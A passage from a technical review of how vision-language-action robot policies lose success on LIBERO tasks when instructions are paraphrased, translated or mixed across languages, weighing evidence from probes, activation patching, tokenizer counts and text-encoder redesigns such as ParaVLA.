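|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.0 → 26.0 | 10.0 → 54.0 | 10.0 → 45.5 | 10.0 → 48.5 |
| π0.5 | 16.0 → 77.0 | 9.5 → 66.0 | 5.5 → 62.0 | 8.5 → 60.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 64.0 → 75.5 | 9.5 → 70.5 | 8.0 → 60.0 | 10.5 → 57.5 |
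| Cosmos Policy | 7.5 → 46.5 | 50.0 → 75.5 | 15.0 → 60.5 | 9.0 → 35.5 |

Averaged over all four suites, π0.5 lost 12 to 22 points with mixed sentences, compared with 38 to 42 with full translations.

Four of the ten Goal instructions contain a noun or verb that no other has, such as "rack", and a different pair of nouns identifies each of the other six. A policy that reacts only to familiar English words could therefore identify any of the ten tasks from the right two words. If the only English word in the sentence is "bowl", the policy has to choose among five tasks.

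In the synonym tests, replacing "stove" with "range" in an otherwise familiar sentence lowered success. Here, using a familiar name in an otherwise unfamiliar sentence restores much of the success. Both results suggest that policies rely heavily on a few words from their training instructions.

The experiment doesn't show whether the foreign part of the sentence contributes anything, because Chen and colleagues didn't test the English words alone. Comparing languages in the table is also risky, because the language model randomly chose which words to replace and there are only ten sentences. OpenVLA-OFT's low score for mixed Chinese could mean that the Chinese sentences happened to keep English words that were less useful. Bilingual people also don't switch languages at random when they speak, so the results don't predict how well a policy would handle their everyday instructions.

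### Is the translation at fault?

A policy might also fail because the translation is bad. Both evaluations used Google's translation service, so they probably share any translation errors, and their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation.

Dong and colleagues had people check the translations and also translated them back into English. The policy's predictions for the back-translated and original instructions agreed in 98 to 99% of cases. This agreement is reassuring but limited evidence that the translations were accurate. In scenes where the policy's predictions barely depend on the instruction, they would agree even if the translation were wrong. Using the same service in both directions can also hide an error, because the second translation may reverse the mistake made in the first.

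An experiment with German separates the effect of translation errors from the effect of the language itself. In *ALLMAN*, Scherer, Tölle and colleagues translated the LIBERO instructions into German with another service, DeepL. The original OpenVLA succeeded in 1% of attempts with the German instructions, averaged over the four suites. When DeepL first translated the German back into English, the success rate was 64%, compared with 76.5% for the original English. Translating twice lowered the success rate by about 12 points, and leaving the instructions in German lowered it by another 63, so poor translation can explain only a small part of the failure.

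A policy that merely ignored the German and acted on the scene should score higher than 1%, so the unfamiliar text probably also disrupted OpenVLA's movements, as irrelevant remarks did on LIBERO-Object.

Two of the Qwen policies succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on Goal with the Chinese translations that Chen and colleagues used. The translations were therefore good enough, and OpenVLA-OFT's failure on the same sentences must come from the policy.

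Translation has a larger effect when a policy has been trained on some of the language. Kirouane and colleagues measured this in policies trained on both English and Greek. One language model produced all the Greek training instructions using a fixed glossary, which translated "stove" with a word that also means "kitchen". A second language model, prompted to write as a Greek speaker would talk, used the everyday word for a hob ring. Switching to the second model's instructions lowered success on Goal by an average of 23.3 points across three training runs (30.8, 24.8 and 14.4).

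The same policies lost only 4.7 points on average when English synonyms replaced nouns in seven of the ten instructions, so the Greek drop is much larger than their usual drop from rewording. Part of the Greek drop may still come from a mistake, since an instruction in the second set says to put the bottle in a "wine store" instead of on the rack. The mistake affects one task in ten, so it can explain at most 10 points.

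A policy's score in a language it partly knows therefore also depends on one translator's choice of words. This hardly matters for a policy that doesn't know the language at all. Kirouane and colleagues trained another policy only on English, and it succeeded in 98.2% of attempts in English, 9.0% in Greek and 7.6% when the Greek instruction was for a different task. Its success in Greek hardly depended on the words, so a poor translation could have lowered its score only slightly.

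### How tokenizers split other languages

Tokenizers split text into many more pieces, or tokens, in some languages than in others. Kirouane and colleagues counted the tokens in the ten Goal instructions using Qwen3-VL-8B's tokenizer. The English versions needed 72 tokens and the Greek ones 274, or 3.81 times as many. "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" takes eight tokens in English, one for each word. Its Greek translation takes 24, most of them single letters.

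Splitting words into single letters could make an instruction harder to follow. A token for "bowl" starts with a vector that carries some of the word's meaning, but a single letter's vector carries almost none, so the backbone has to assemble the word from its letters. Sentences that differ in one noun also share most of their letters and letter sequences, so the policy might confuse them. In one training run, the policy succeeded in 94% of attempts when told in Greek to put the bowl on top of the cabinet and in none when told to put the wine bottle there. Kirouane and colleagues note that heavy splitting would be expected to cause this kind of confusion, but the tasks that failed changed from run to run.

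Kirouane and colleagues' comparison of two models is evidence against splitting as the main cause. The tokenizer of the smaller, mostly English model needed only 150 tokens for the same Greek instructions, 2.08 times as many as for English. If the token count were decisive, this model should have learned Greek more easily. But when the researchers trained both models to generate video from captions, the smaller one produced only noise from Greek captions, while the larger one learned to produce recognisable robot scenes. A low token count therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a language, though the comparison doesn't show why the larger model did better, because the two also differ in size and pretraining data.

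The results from Dong and colleagues are harder to interpret. On Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT did best in French, Spanish and Portuguese (63 to 64%), followed by Vietnamese (59%), and worst in the five languages that don't use the Latin alphabet (49 to 57%). Tokenizers built mainly for English tend to split words in those five languages into more pieces, which may partly explain the lower scores. But languages that use the Latin alphabet also share words with English, which may help too. "Ketchup" is the same in French and Portuguese, and Google's Portuguese version of one LIBERO instruction leaves "cream cheese" in English, so the instruction is unintentionally code-switched.

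## Where the meaning is lost between the text and the movement

An instruction's meaning can still be lost after tokenization. The backbone may encode a paraphrase or translation as a different task, the action head may respond wrongly to a correct encoding, or the robot may choose the right task but execute it poorly. The robots' behaviour suggests that poor execution causes few of the failures. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the other two explanations apart. This internal evidence is fairly good for one small policy with mild paraphrases and mixed for other policies.

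### Comparing failed paths with successful ones

Kim and colleagues recorded the gripper's path in every attempt on LIBERO-Para. Successful paths for the same task hardly differ, because the training demonstrations follow much the same route. The researchers therefore averaged the successful paths for each policy and task, using 50 points per path, and measured how far each failed path was from this average.

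A robot may follow the right path more slowly than usual, so comparing positions at equal times would exaggerate the difference. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching each point on one path with one or more points on the other, always moving forward, so that the total distance is as small as possible. If *x* with index *i* is a point on the failed path and *y* with index *j* is a point on the average path, the smallest total up to that pair is

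$$D(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The total at the end of both paths, divided by their length, is the distance between them.

For each task, Kim and colleagues set the threshold at the largest distance of any successful attempt. They treat a failure within the threshold as a slip in carrying out the right task, and a failure beyond it as a sign that the robot was doing something else.

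| Policy | Failures near the correct path (% of attempts) | Failures far from it (% of attempts) | Far failures as a share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 1.6 | 33.7 | 95.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 1.8 | 22.2 | 92.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 4.2 | 49.5 | 92.2 |
| π0.5 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 3.3 | 33.0 | 90.9 |
| X-VLA | 5.2 | 32.7 | 86.3 |
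| π0.5, only the action head trained | 12.5 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

This threshold is lenient because a single unusual success can raise it. Kim and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds that left out the most distant 1, 5 or 10% of successes. Under the strictest, the share of far failures for the last policy in the table rose from 79.5% to about 98.5%. But a stricter threshold can only raise this share, so this check can't test whether the method overstates it.

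A failed path can be far from the successful ones even when the robot attempted the right task. Suppose the robot drops the bowl on the way to the plate. A successful attempt ends as soon as the task is complete, but a failed one continues, and the robot may wander around the table. Kim and colleagues cut each failed path at the length of the longest success, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The distance is also measured over the whole path, so it doesn't show when the robot left the correct route. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the paths differ "from the outset".

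They suggest that π0.5 with a frozen backbone is the exception because the backbone still identifies the task but an unadapted action head carries it out badly. But the action head is the only part they trained in this configuration. A simpler explanation is that this policy fails 21% of attempts even with canonical instructions, so many of its near failures are probably unrelated to the wording.

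### Which task the robot completes

Checking whether the robot completed a different task is more direct than comparing paths. Kirouane and colleagues found that the robot had done so in 82% of their policy's failures with Greek instructions and in none of its failures with English ones. The English result means little, because the policy succeeds about 96% of the time in English and so fails only about four times in 100 attempts.

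With the Greek instruction for a different task, the share was 79%. Kirouane and colleagues conclude that a failure with a correct Greek instruction looks just like the response to an unrelated command. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a robot that obeyed the wrong instruction would also be counted as completing "a different task". But obedience can't explain most of these cases, because the robot put the bowl on the cabinet 38 times and only about ten of the hundred wrong instructions asked for that.

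Some mistakes preserve part of the meaning. The policy put the bowl on top of the cabinet eight times when the Greek instruction was to put the wine bottle there. The destination was still correct, so the instruction had some effect on what the policy did.

The stage at which a failure begins is a weaker clue to its cause. Of the 100 multilingual failures that Dong and colleagues examined, 53 began on the way to the target, 18 at the grasp, 10 while placing an object, 9 while opening or closing something, 7 while turning a control and 3 while pushing. A mistake about meaning can appear late, as when a robot picks up the correct bowl but takes it to the stove instead of the plate. An early failure can also be a problem of movement, such as a clumsy reach for the right object.

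Behaviour alone can't show which part of the network caused a failure. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a fine-tuned policy still reached for the usual pear in all ten attempts when the instruction named a peach instead. When the researchers moved the objects, it grasped the target in its new place in only 3 of 18 attempts and otherwise went to the old location. The paper attributes the failure to the action head, but the policy would behave the same way if the backbone encoded the pear and peach instructions almost identically.

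### Is the task still encoded?

Researchers can test whether a policy's internal representation contains information about the task by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the task from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the representation contains that information.

*Encoded but Not in Control* applied such probes to the instruction tokens in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, so these representations still encoded its identity, even though the policies did not reliably go to the object.

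This test is easy to pass, because the instruction contains the object's name. A probe can succeed just because "ketchup" and "butter" produce different vectors, which they already do at the network's input. A stricter test for paraphrases would train the probe on canonical instructions and then test it on new names for the same objects. Neither test would show whether the action head uses the information that the probe decodes.

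Images can also make a probe's result misleading. *ReSteer* (2026) reports that a linear probe could identify the task from a policy's visual representations alone while the robot was moving. A probe's success on representations that combine text and images therefore doesn't necessarily show that they contain information from the instruction.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examined instructions that trigger a familiar but wrong movement, comparing the representation that π0.5's action head receives with those for known tasks. The task that the robot carried out was the closest match in 34 of 45 cases and among the three closest in 43. This suggests that the wrong task is often already present in the backbone's output, before the action head computes any movement.

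The two findings are compatible because a probe can recover the word "butter" from a representation that still resembles, overall, the one for fetching the ketchup.

### Matching paraphrases to tasks

Yin and Zhang argue that the backbone retains the requested task but the action head fails to turn it into the right movement. They base their redesigned models on this diagnosis and support it with four experiments, one on three policies and the others mainly on VLA-Adapter.

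In the first experiment, they gave each policy a camera image and a paraphrase and recorded the chunk of actions it produced. They then gave it the same image with each of the ten canonical LIBERO-Goal instructions and checked which of the ten action chunks was closest. After subtracting an average action and scaling every chunk to the same length, they calculated

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\min_{j}\; \lVert \bar a_n^{\,p} - \bar a_{n,j}^{\,c} \rVert = y_n\Big]$$

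Here *M* is the number of cases, *aᵖ* is the chunk for the paraphrase, *aᶜ* with index *j* is the chunk for canonical task *j*, and *y* is the requested task. Chance would give 0.1. The table shows the result alongside each policy's success rates for the ten canonical instructions and the ten paraphrases that Yin and Zhang wrote.

| Policy | Match rate | Change in actions from a paraphrase, relative to a wrong task | Success, canonical (%) | Success, paraphrase (%) |
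|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.675 | 0.36 | 94 | 56 |
| SmolVLA | 0.516 | 0.53 | 92 | 7 |
| π0.5 | 0.941 | 0.25 | 96 | 90 |

All three policies did far better than chance. But these numbers describe the actions that come out of the action head, so they don't show what the backbone passed to it. The match rate is also close to the success rate for π0.5 and, less closely, for VLA-Adapter. Perhaps these two policies start the right movement only when they go on to succeed.

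By contrast, SmolVLA's first actions match the right task about half the time, yet it completes only 7% of the tasks. A match is only the nearest of ten action chunks, so it can still differ noticeably from SmolVLA's actions, and small errors may build up as the robot moves. The images are from the start of each attempt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens later.

Yin and Zhang also applied this kind of measure to layers inside the networks. They set three conditions in advance for identifying a point where meaning is lost in every architecture. Information about the task had to drop clearly at that point, replacing the features there had to remove at least half of the difference in actions, and inserting features from a wrong task had to steer the policy towards that task. No model met all three conditions.

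### Swapping in the right features

Their second experiment uses activation patching. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains, this method starts with a clean run of the network and a corrupted one. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the internal values at one place with those from the clean run, and measures how much the output changes. A large change shows that the values at that place affect the behaviour.

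For Yin and Zhang, the clean run used the canonical instruction and the corrupted run used a paraphrase, with the same image and robot state. They measured how much of the difference in actions the replacement removed:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{d(\text{patched},\ \text{canonical})}{d(\text{paraphrase},\ \text{canonical})}$$

VLA-Adapter's action module has 24 blocks. Replacing only the backbone features that enter the last block removed 96.8% of the difference and raised success from 60% to 96%. When Yin and Zhang inserted features from a different task, the actions shifted towards that task.

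The experiment shows that the features entering this one block largely determine which task VLA-Adapter performs. It doesn't prove their claim that the correct task information survives the backbone and that the action module mishandles it, because the replacement features come from a run with the canonical instruction and so already contain that information. The swap should work equally well if the original instruction were a string of random letters that gave the backbone no information about the task.

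The other two policies have no such control point. Replacing the features at the best single layer removed only 10.5% of the difference for SmolVLA and 31.3% for π0.5. Their action heads draw on many layers of the backbone, so changing one layer leaves the others with values from the paraphrase. The backbone's output may therefore still matter despite these low percentages.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested this by replacing everything that π0.5's action head receives from the backbone with the backbone's output for a different task. The robot ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of the 200 control attempts without the replacement. It completed neither task, though it had completed its original task in every control attempt. The inserted output came from the other task's first camera image and was never updated, so the robot was acting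 without current images, which may explain why it could head for an object but not finish the task.

### Changing the image and removing the wording

Two further experiments by Yin and Zhang are more informative about paraphrases because they don't insert the correct answer. Both use VLA-Adapter. Its backbone processes the instruction together with the current camera image, and a separate path also brings visual information to the action module.

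One experiment replaced the image in the language branch with a fixed dummy image and left the other visual path unchanged. Success on all of LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. A fixed natural image raised it by only 7.2 points. Since neither image shows which task to do, the paraphrases must have contained usable information that the changing camera images had partly obscured.

Yin and Zhang call this joint processing of image and text the root cause. The 14.8-point gain closes only 29% of the gap between 46.8% and the 98.2% the policy reaches with canonical instructions. The difference between the two replacement images suggests that the size of the effect depends on which image the language branch receives.

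The other experiment looks for a systematic difference between canonical and reworded instructions. Yin and Zhang took eight of the ten tasks and estimated 32 directions in the backbone's output that consistently separate paraphrases from canonical instructions. They then removed these directions from the output for the other two tasks, and repeated the procedure until every task had been among those left out. If the columns of *U* are the 32 directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, removing them from a representation *h* gives

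$$h' = h - U U^{\top} h$$

The relative difference between the actions for a paraphrase and those for its canonical instruction fell from 0.436 to 0.228. Removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439, so deleting part of the representation doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Success rose from 11 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20.

This is the best evidence for Yin and Zhang's claim. The directions come from other tasks, and removing them can't add information about which task the instruction describes. If the policy then chooses correctly, the paraphrase's representation must already have contained that information.

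Twenty attempts is a small sample, however. A difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 7 to 57 points. The removal also left about half of the difference in actions.

The result may not extend to new object names, which cause the largest losses on LIBERO-Para. Yin and Zhang's ten paraphrases keep almost all the nouns, and VLA-Adapter's 56% success on them suggests that they used the same sentences here. A shift in style, such as from "turn on the stove" to "switch the stove on", could be similar across tasks. Replacing "stove" with "range" is specific to one object, so directions learned from tasks without a stove are less likely to correct it.

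### Is the action head at fault?

For VLA-Adapter and mild paraphrases, then, the backbone's output often still encodes the requested task. But the backbone represents two equivalent instructions differently, and the action head, which was trained only on the canonical wording, responds differently to them. Either a backbone that ignored the change in wording or an action head that tolerated it would solve the problem, so whether the action head is at fault depends partly on how the problem is described.

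The same conclusion hasn't yet been established for SmolVLA or π0.5. Yin and Zhang report the dummy-image and direction-removal results only for VLA-Adapter. For π0.5, the comparison of backbone outputs suggests that the wrong task is often already present before the action head. A more direct test would be to remove wording directions from all the layers that π0.5's action head uses, then try both mild paraphrases and new names.

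Results from Chen and colleagues show that the action head matters, but that it can't compensate for a backbone that works poorly in the language of the instructions. They tested four Qwen3-VL policies with different action heads on LIBERO-Goal. With Chinese instructions, which this backbone handles well, the policies lost between 2 and 32 points compared with English. With French instructions, which it handles poorly, all four lost between 78 and 90. Training could have changed the backbone differently in each policy, so these results don't completely isolate the effect of the action head.

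### When the words matter during a task

The experiments so far ask where in the network an instruction goes wrong. Dong and colleagues asked when it matters during an attempt. They used gradients, which describe how much the robot's action would change if an input vector changed very slightly. At each time step *t*, they averaged the size of the gradient over the language tokens *L* and over the visual tokens *V*, and divided one by the other:

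$$r_t = \frac{\dfrac{1}{|L|}\displaystyle\sum_{x \in L}\left\lVert \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x}\right\rVert}{\dfrac{1}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{x \in V}\left\lVert \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x}\right\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here *a* is the action and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means the average language token affects the action strongly compared with the average visual token. The calculation needs only attempts with English instructions, so it can identify sensitive moments before anyone translates the instructions.

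The ratio compares the average gradient per token, not the total influence of text and images. If an instruction has eight tokens, the images have 512, and the ratio is 1, the gradients of the visual tokens add up to 64 times those of the language tokens. A ratio can also be high because the image matters little at that moment, rather than because the words matter a lot. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, whereas replacing "stove" with "range" or a Greek word changes the vector a lot.

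Dong and colleagues also measured the distance, at each step, between the policy's internal representations under the translated and English instructions. The differences were concentrated in certain parts of a task, often the same parts across languages. Steps with larger differences tended to have higher gradient ratios in all four LIBERO suites.

This correlation doesn't show that the differences at those steps cause the failures. If the robot has already taken a different path, the camera shows a different scene, so a later difference in the representation may come from the image. The paper's step-wise alignment is closer to a causal test. Shifting π0.5's representation towards English examples helped more at high-ratio steps than at random ones, but shifting it at every step helped about as much. OpenVLA-OFT stayed near its floor on LIBERO-Goal in every case.

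### Distance between languages

To compare languages, Chen and colleagues averaged each instruction's vectors in one middle layer and plotted the results for π0.5 and for a policy that combines Qwen3-VL with a flow-matching action head. In the Qwen policy, Chinese instructions were close to their English equivalents, while French, Russian and Arabic ones were far away. In π0.5, all four languages were far from English.

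Success rates on LIBERO-Goal follow the same division. The Qwen policy reached 86.5% in Chinese but only 7.0% in French, 10.0% in Russian and 15.5% in Arabic. π0.5 reached at most 16.0% in any of these four languages. Chen and colleagues conclude that a shift in the representation may contribute to the failures.

Their evidence is a set of plots without a correlation coefficient, and the plots mostly separate one language that works from several that don't. Distance from English may not explain even that difference, because Qwen's pretraining included Chinese, which could both bring Chinese sentences closer to English ones and teach the model what the words mean.

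A better test is to move the representations closer together and measure success again. Chen and colleagues did this during training by adding a term to the loss that pulls the representations of translated instructions towards those of their English equivalents. The resulting policy succeeded more often in other languages than one trained on the same multilingual data without the term. This supports the idea that the distance itself does some harm, although the added term can also change other things in the backbone.

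## How the drop depends on the size and type of the language backbone

Published scores only partly support the expectation that policies with larger language backbones lose less performance when someone rewords an instruction. A larger backbone has usually been trained on more text, so it should handle more synonyms and languages, but the policy may not retain that ability. How developers trained the model, and which text encoder it uses, can matter more than its size.

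### Size and paraphrase scores

The first six rows of this table come from Kim and colleagues and the last two from Yin and Zhang. Sizes are in billions of parameters and success rates are in percent.

| Model | Size | Backbone | Canonical | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 7.5 | Llama 2 | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 7.5 | Llama 2 | 96.1 | 63.7 |
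| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | Qwen3-VL | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | PaliGemma | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 | Florence-2 | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 | Qwen2.5 | 98.2 | 46.3 |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 | SmolVLM | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| ParaVLA | 0.33 | T5, for text only | 92.0 | 72.5 |

Larger models don't always score higher. OpenVLA-OFT is only 2.6 points ahead of X-VLA, which is about an eighth of its size, and ParaVLA, the smallest, has the second-highest score. Apart from ParaVLA, scores rise with size from SmolVLA up to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and only OpenVLA-OFT breaks the trend.

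ParaVLA's 0.33 billion parameters count only those active at each control step. Its text encoder, which runs once per task, has about the same number, so the whole system is about as large as VLA-Adapter. SmolVLA's canonical score is 72.0% here but 92% in a separate test of 100 attempts. Its 4.5% on paraphrases is below the 10% that a policy would reach by always turning on the stove, so the unfamiliar wording probably disrupts its movements as well as its choice of task.

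The models also differ in robot training data and backbone age, not only in size. X-VLA and VLA-Adapter both have backbones of about 0.5 billion parameters, yet their paraphrase scores are 15.8 points apart. X-VLA's developers pretrained it on 290,000 robot episodes, while VLA-Adapter had no robot pretraining. The two best models in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5, were trained on very large robot datasets. OpenVLA-OFT has the oldest backbone, from 2023.

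The method of fine-tuning differs too. The developers of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 updated all the weights. OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and VLA-Adapter used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows, with *r* equal to 32 or 64 in these models. The two fully tuned models did best, possibly because of their extra pretraining, even though the smaller change would seem more likely to protect the backbone's knowledge of English.

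In *TBD-VLA* (2026), large-scale pretraining raised one policy's success under the language changes of LIBERO-Plus by 25 points. Some of this gain may come from better control in general. But without pretraining, the policy completed 83% of Goal tasks when only the lighting changed and 44% when the instruction changed, so poor control alone can't explain its failures under language changes.

An exploratory test in *Harness Compilation* (2026) suggests that small models can control a robot about equally well but differ greatly in how they handle text. On a modified version of LIBERO-Plus, a tuned SmolVLA succeeded in 12.7% of attempts and X-VLA in 63.9%. When software replaced each instruction with the most similar of the ten training instructions, the success rates were 63.2% and 65.0%, so almost the whole gap came from the text. Paraphrasing may not explain all of it, because some instructions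 also contained stray tags, and removing the tags produced most of the gain for an untuned SmolVLA.

### Changing only the backbone

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to change only the backbone and keep the action head and training the same. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six frozen backbones of 2 to 552 billion parameters, giving each an action head with the same design and the same random starting weights.

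With canonical instructions on LIBERO-Goal, the success rate rose with size within each model family. Cosmos-Reason2 scored 83.2% with 2 billion parameters, 88.6% with 8 billion and 95.2% with 32 billion. Qwen3-VL scored 90.4% with 2 billion and 93.2% with 32 billion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion, scored 96.8%. Scores on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object were close to 100% at every size, so the larger backbones probably helped the policy tell the ten Goal instructions apart rather than control the robot better.

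The robustness tests that Yu and colleagues took from LIBERO-PRO change the objects and surroundings but not the wording. Larger backbones helped less consistently on these tests than on the canonical ones. The largest backbone did best, averaging 45.1%, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 22.8%, below the 29.3% of its 2-billion version. A larger model from the same family can therefore do better on the canonical test and worse on an unfamiliar one, so canonical scores are a poor predictor of performance on paraphrased instructions.

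*VLM4VLA* (2026) uses a similar design, with Qwen3-VL backbones of 2 to 30 billion parameters in a single policy set-up. Running LIBERO-Para on policies like these would measure the effect of size much better than comparing OpenVLA-OFT with X-VLA.

### Reading the instruction without the image

Yin and Zhang think policies fail on paraphrased instructions largely because the backbone processes the words together with a changing camera image. Their redesign, Grounded Semantic Re-binding, gives the instruction to a separate text encoder that does not receive the image. This encoder is T5-large, an older language model from Google, which they keep frozen. The policy combines T5's output with the visual information later, and a new action head learns from scratch how to use both.

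The details depend on the policy. In VLA-Adapter, the original Qwen backbone still receives the camera image, but its text input is always "perform the task", so it no longer gives the action module any information about which task to do. T5 encodes the real instruction, a small trained layer adjusts the size of T5's output vectors, and each of the 24 action blocks uses those vectors through a separate attention step.

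In SmolVLA, the T5 vectors enter earlier, at the positions where the backbone normally holds the words of the instruction. If *h* is the vector at such a position and *T* the adjusted output of T5, the new vector is

$$\tilde h = h + g \cdot \mathrm{Attention}(h, T)$$

where *g* is a learned weight that starts at 1. (The formula leaves out a step that normalises the vectors.) The result then passes through SmolVLA's remaining layers together with the image. π0.5 uses the same kind of connection but keeps its original instruction as well, because it already handles paraphrases fairly well.

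Yin and Zhang trained all three versions with only the ten canonical Goal instructions. They then ran one attempt for each of the 4,092 paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. These are the success rates in percent, before and after the redesign:

| Policy | Canonical | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 → 98.0 | 46.8 → 70.9 |
| SmolVLA | 72.0 → 78.0 | 4.5 → 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 73.6 → 75.6 |

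Some of VLA-Adapter's gain must come from paraphrases with new object names, the hardest kind. Only 1,965 of the paraphrases keep the original name, so even if the redesigned policy succeeded on all of them, it would need to succeed on 44% of the rest to reach 70.9% overall. The original VLA-Adapter succeeded on 29% of the paraphrases with new names.

Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter while still giving the instruction to the Qwen backbone raised success only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Yin and Zhang tested the two text inputs by giving them conflicting instructions. Success fell to 5.1% when Qwen received the wrong instruction, but was still 44.0% when T5 received it. The policy had learned to rely on Qwen and made little use of T5. During training, either input is enough to identify all ten tasks, so the loss does not steer the policy toward the one that will work better with new wordings.

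In the same test, π0.5 still succeeded in 74.0% of attempts when T5 received a wrong instruction, only 1.6 points below its usual score. This shows that π0.5 gained so little because most of its ability to handle paraphrases comes from its own backbone. When Yin and Zhang trained it for twice as long, its small loss on canonical instructions disappeared, and it scored 96.0% on those instructions and 75.8% on paraphrases.

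Adding T5 beside the original instruction raised SmolVLA's paraphrase success to only 13.5%. Yin and Zhang conclude that the T5 output has to enter early enough to interact with the image. However, the version that reached 49.1% also replaced the original instruction with "perform the task", and the VLA-Adapter results suggest that removing the old text input may account for much of the gain.

Yin and Zhang also checked whether extra trainable parameters could explain the improvement in VLA-Adapter. They report the same 46.82% success rate for the original policy, for one with extra parameters and no language model, and for one with Qwen-VL in place of T5. Three separately trained policies are very unlikely to all succeed in exactly 1,916 of 4,092 attempts, so a smaller test of 100 attempts is safer evidence. In that test, only T5 improved success on paraphrases, from 56% to 75%.

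The small real-robot pilot also supports the redesign. The unmodified VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction was, and failed every attempt. With canonical instructions, the redesigned version always succeeded at three of the six tasks and never at the other three. With 40 demonstrations of each task, T5 thus helped the robot learn to tell some of the tasks apart.

### ParaVLA and the choice of text encoder

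Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a policy without a vision-language model. T5 encodes the instruction, the image encoder DINOv2 processes the two camera views, and their outputs are combined only in the action head.

ParaVLA succeeded in 92 of 100 attempts with canonical instructions and 91 of 100 with paraphrases. Yin and Zhang call this near-perfect robustness, but the test uses one mild paraphrase per task, and the paraphrases keep almost all the nouns. On the full LIBERO-Para suite, ParaVLA reached 72.5%, about 19.5 points below its canonical score. π0.5 lost 19.4 points in the same study. Matching a much larger policy is a good result for a small one, but rewording still makes ParaVLA fail much more often.

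ParaVLA's successes extend to difficult paraphrases. Its PRIDE score, which gives more weight to distant paraphrases, is 66.9, which is 7.7% below its success rate in relative terms. This gap is smaller than for any of the seven configurations Kim and colleagues tested.

The most informative experiment replaced T5 with the language decoder from SmolVLM and left the rest of the design unchanged. Success was 85% with canonical instructions and 41% with paraphrases. The text encoder in this design doesn't receive the image, so joint processing of words and images can't explain the 44-point drop, and the encoder itself must contribute to it. This weakens the claim that joint processing is the root cause of paraphrase failures, although the experiments with dummy images showed that it contributes in VLA-Adapter.

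It is still unclear why T5 does so much better. One possible reason is that a T5 encoder processes each word using the words before and after it, while a decoder uses only the earlier ones. In "switch the stove on", a decoder computes the vector for "switch" without using "stove" or "on". The two models also learned from different text with different training objectives. Testing several encoders and decoders of similar size in ParaVLA would help separate these explanations.

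Yin and Zhang acknowledge that ParaVLA did not improve with a larger DINOv2 model in the way that vision-language models usually do as they grow. A policy for ten tabletop tasks may not need a vision-language model's visual knowledge, but a robot that has to find unfamiliar objects in a real kitchen probably does.

### Frozen and tuned backbones

Fine-tuning on a few canonical sentences might damage a backbone's knowledge of language, so freezing the backbone looks like an obvious remedy. Three versions of π0.5 show that it isn't that simple. The first two come from Kim and colleagues and the third from Yin and Zhang:

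| Training of π0.5 on LIBERO | Canonical (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone and action head tuned together | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| Backbone never tuned on LIBERO, action head tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 |
| Backbone tuned on LIBERO first, then frozen while a new action head learned | 93.0 | 73.6 |

In the second version, training on LIBERO changed only the 300 million parameters of the action head and left the image encoder and language model as they were. Although this preserved the backbone's earlier knowledge, the policy did worse than the fully tuned version on the original instructions and lost a larger share of its successes when the wording changed (50%, compared with 27%).

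The third version's backbone was also frozen while its action head learned, but it had already adapted to LIBERO, and this version did about as well on paraphrases as the fully tuned policy. More training of the action head can't explain the difference, since Yin and Zhang used 3.2 million training examples for this stage and Kim and colleagues used 7.7 million, counting repeats. The second version probably failed so often because its backbone had never learned to represent LIBERO's scenes and tasks in a form the action head could use.

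A different action head can recover some of the canonical success lost when the backbone is frozen. The frozen backbones in *ScaleVLA* had no LIBERO training either, but they reached 83% to 97% on the canonical Goal instructions. Yu and colleagues placed four trainable layers between the backbone and a large action head, so that image and word vectors could interact again during policy training.

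Results with Greek point the other way. Kirouane and colleagues trained a policy on English and Greek instructions while freezing its text tower, the Qwen3-VL-8B model that processes the instructions. Across three runs, the policy succeeded in about 96% of attempts in English and 49% to 80% in Greek. When they trained the text tower too, success fell to between 13% and 30% in Greek and to about 82% in English.

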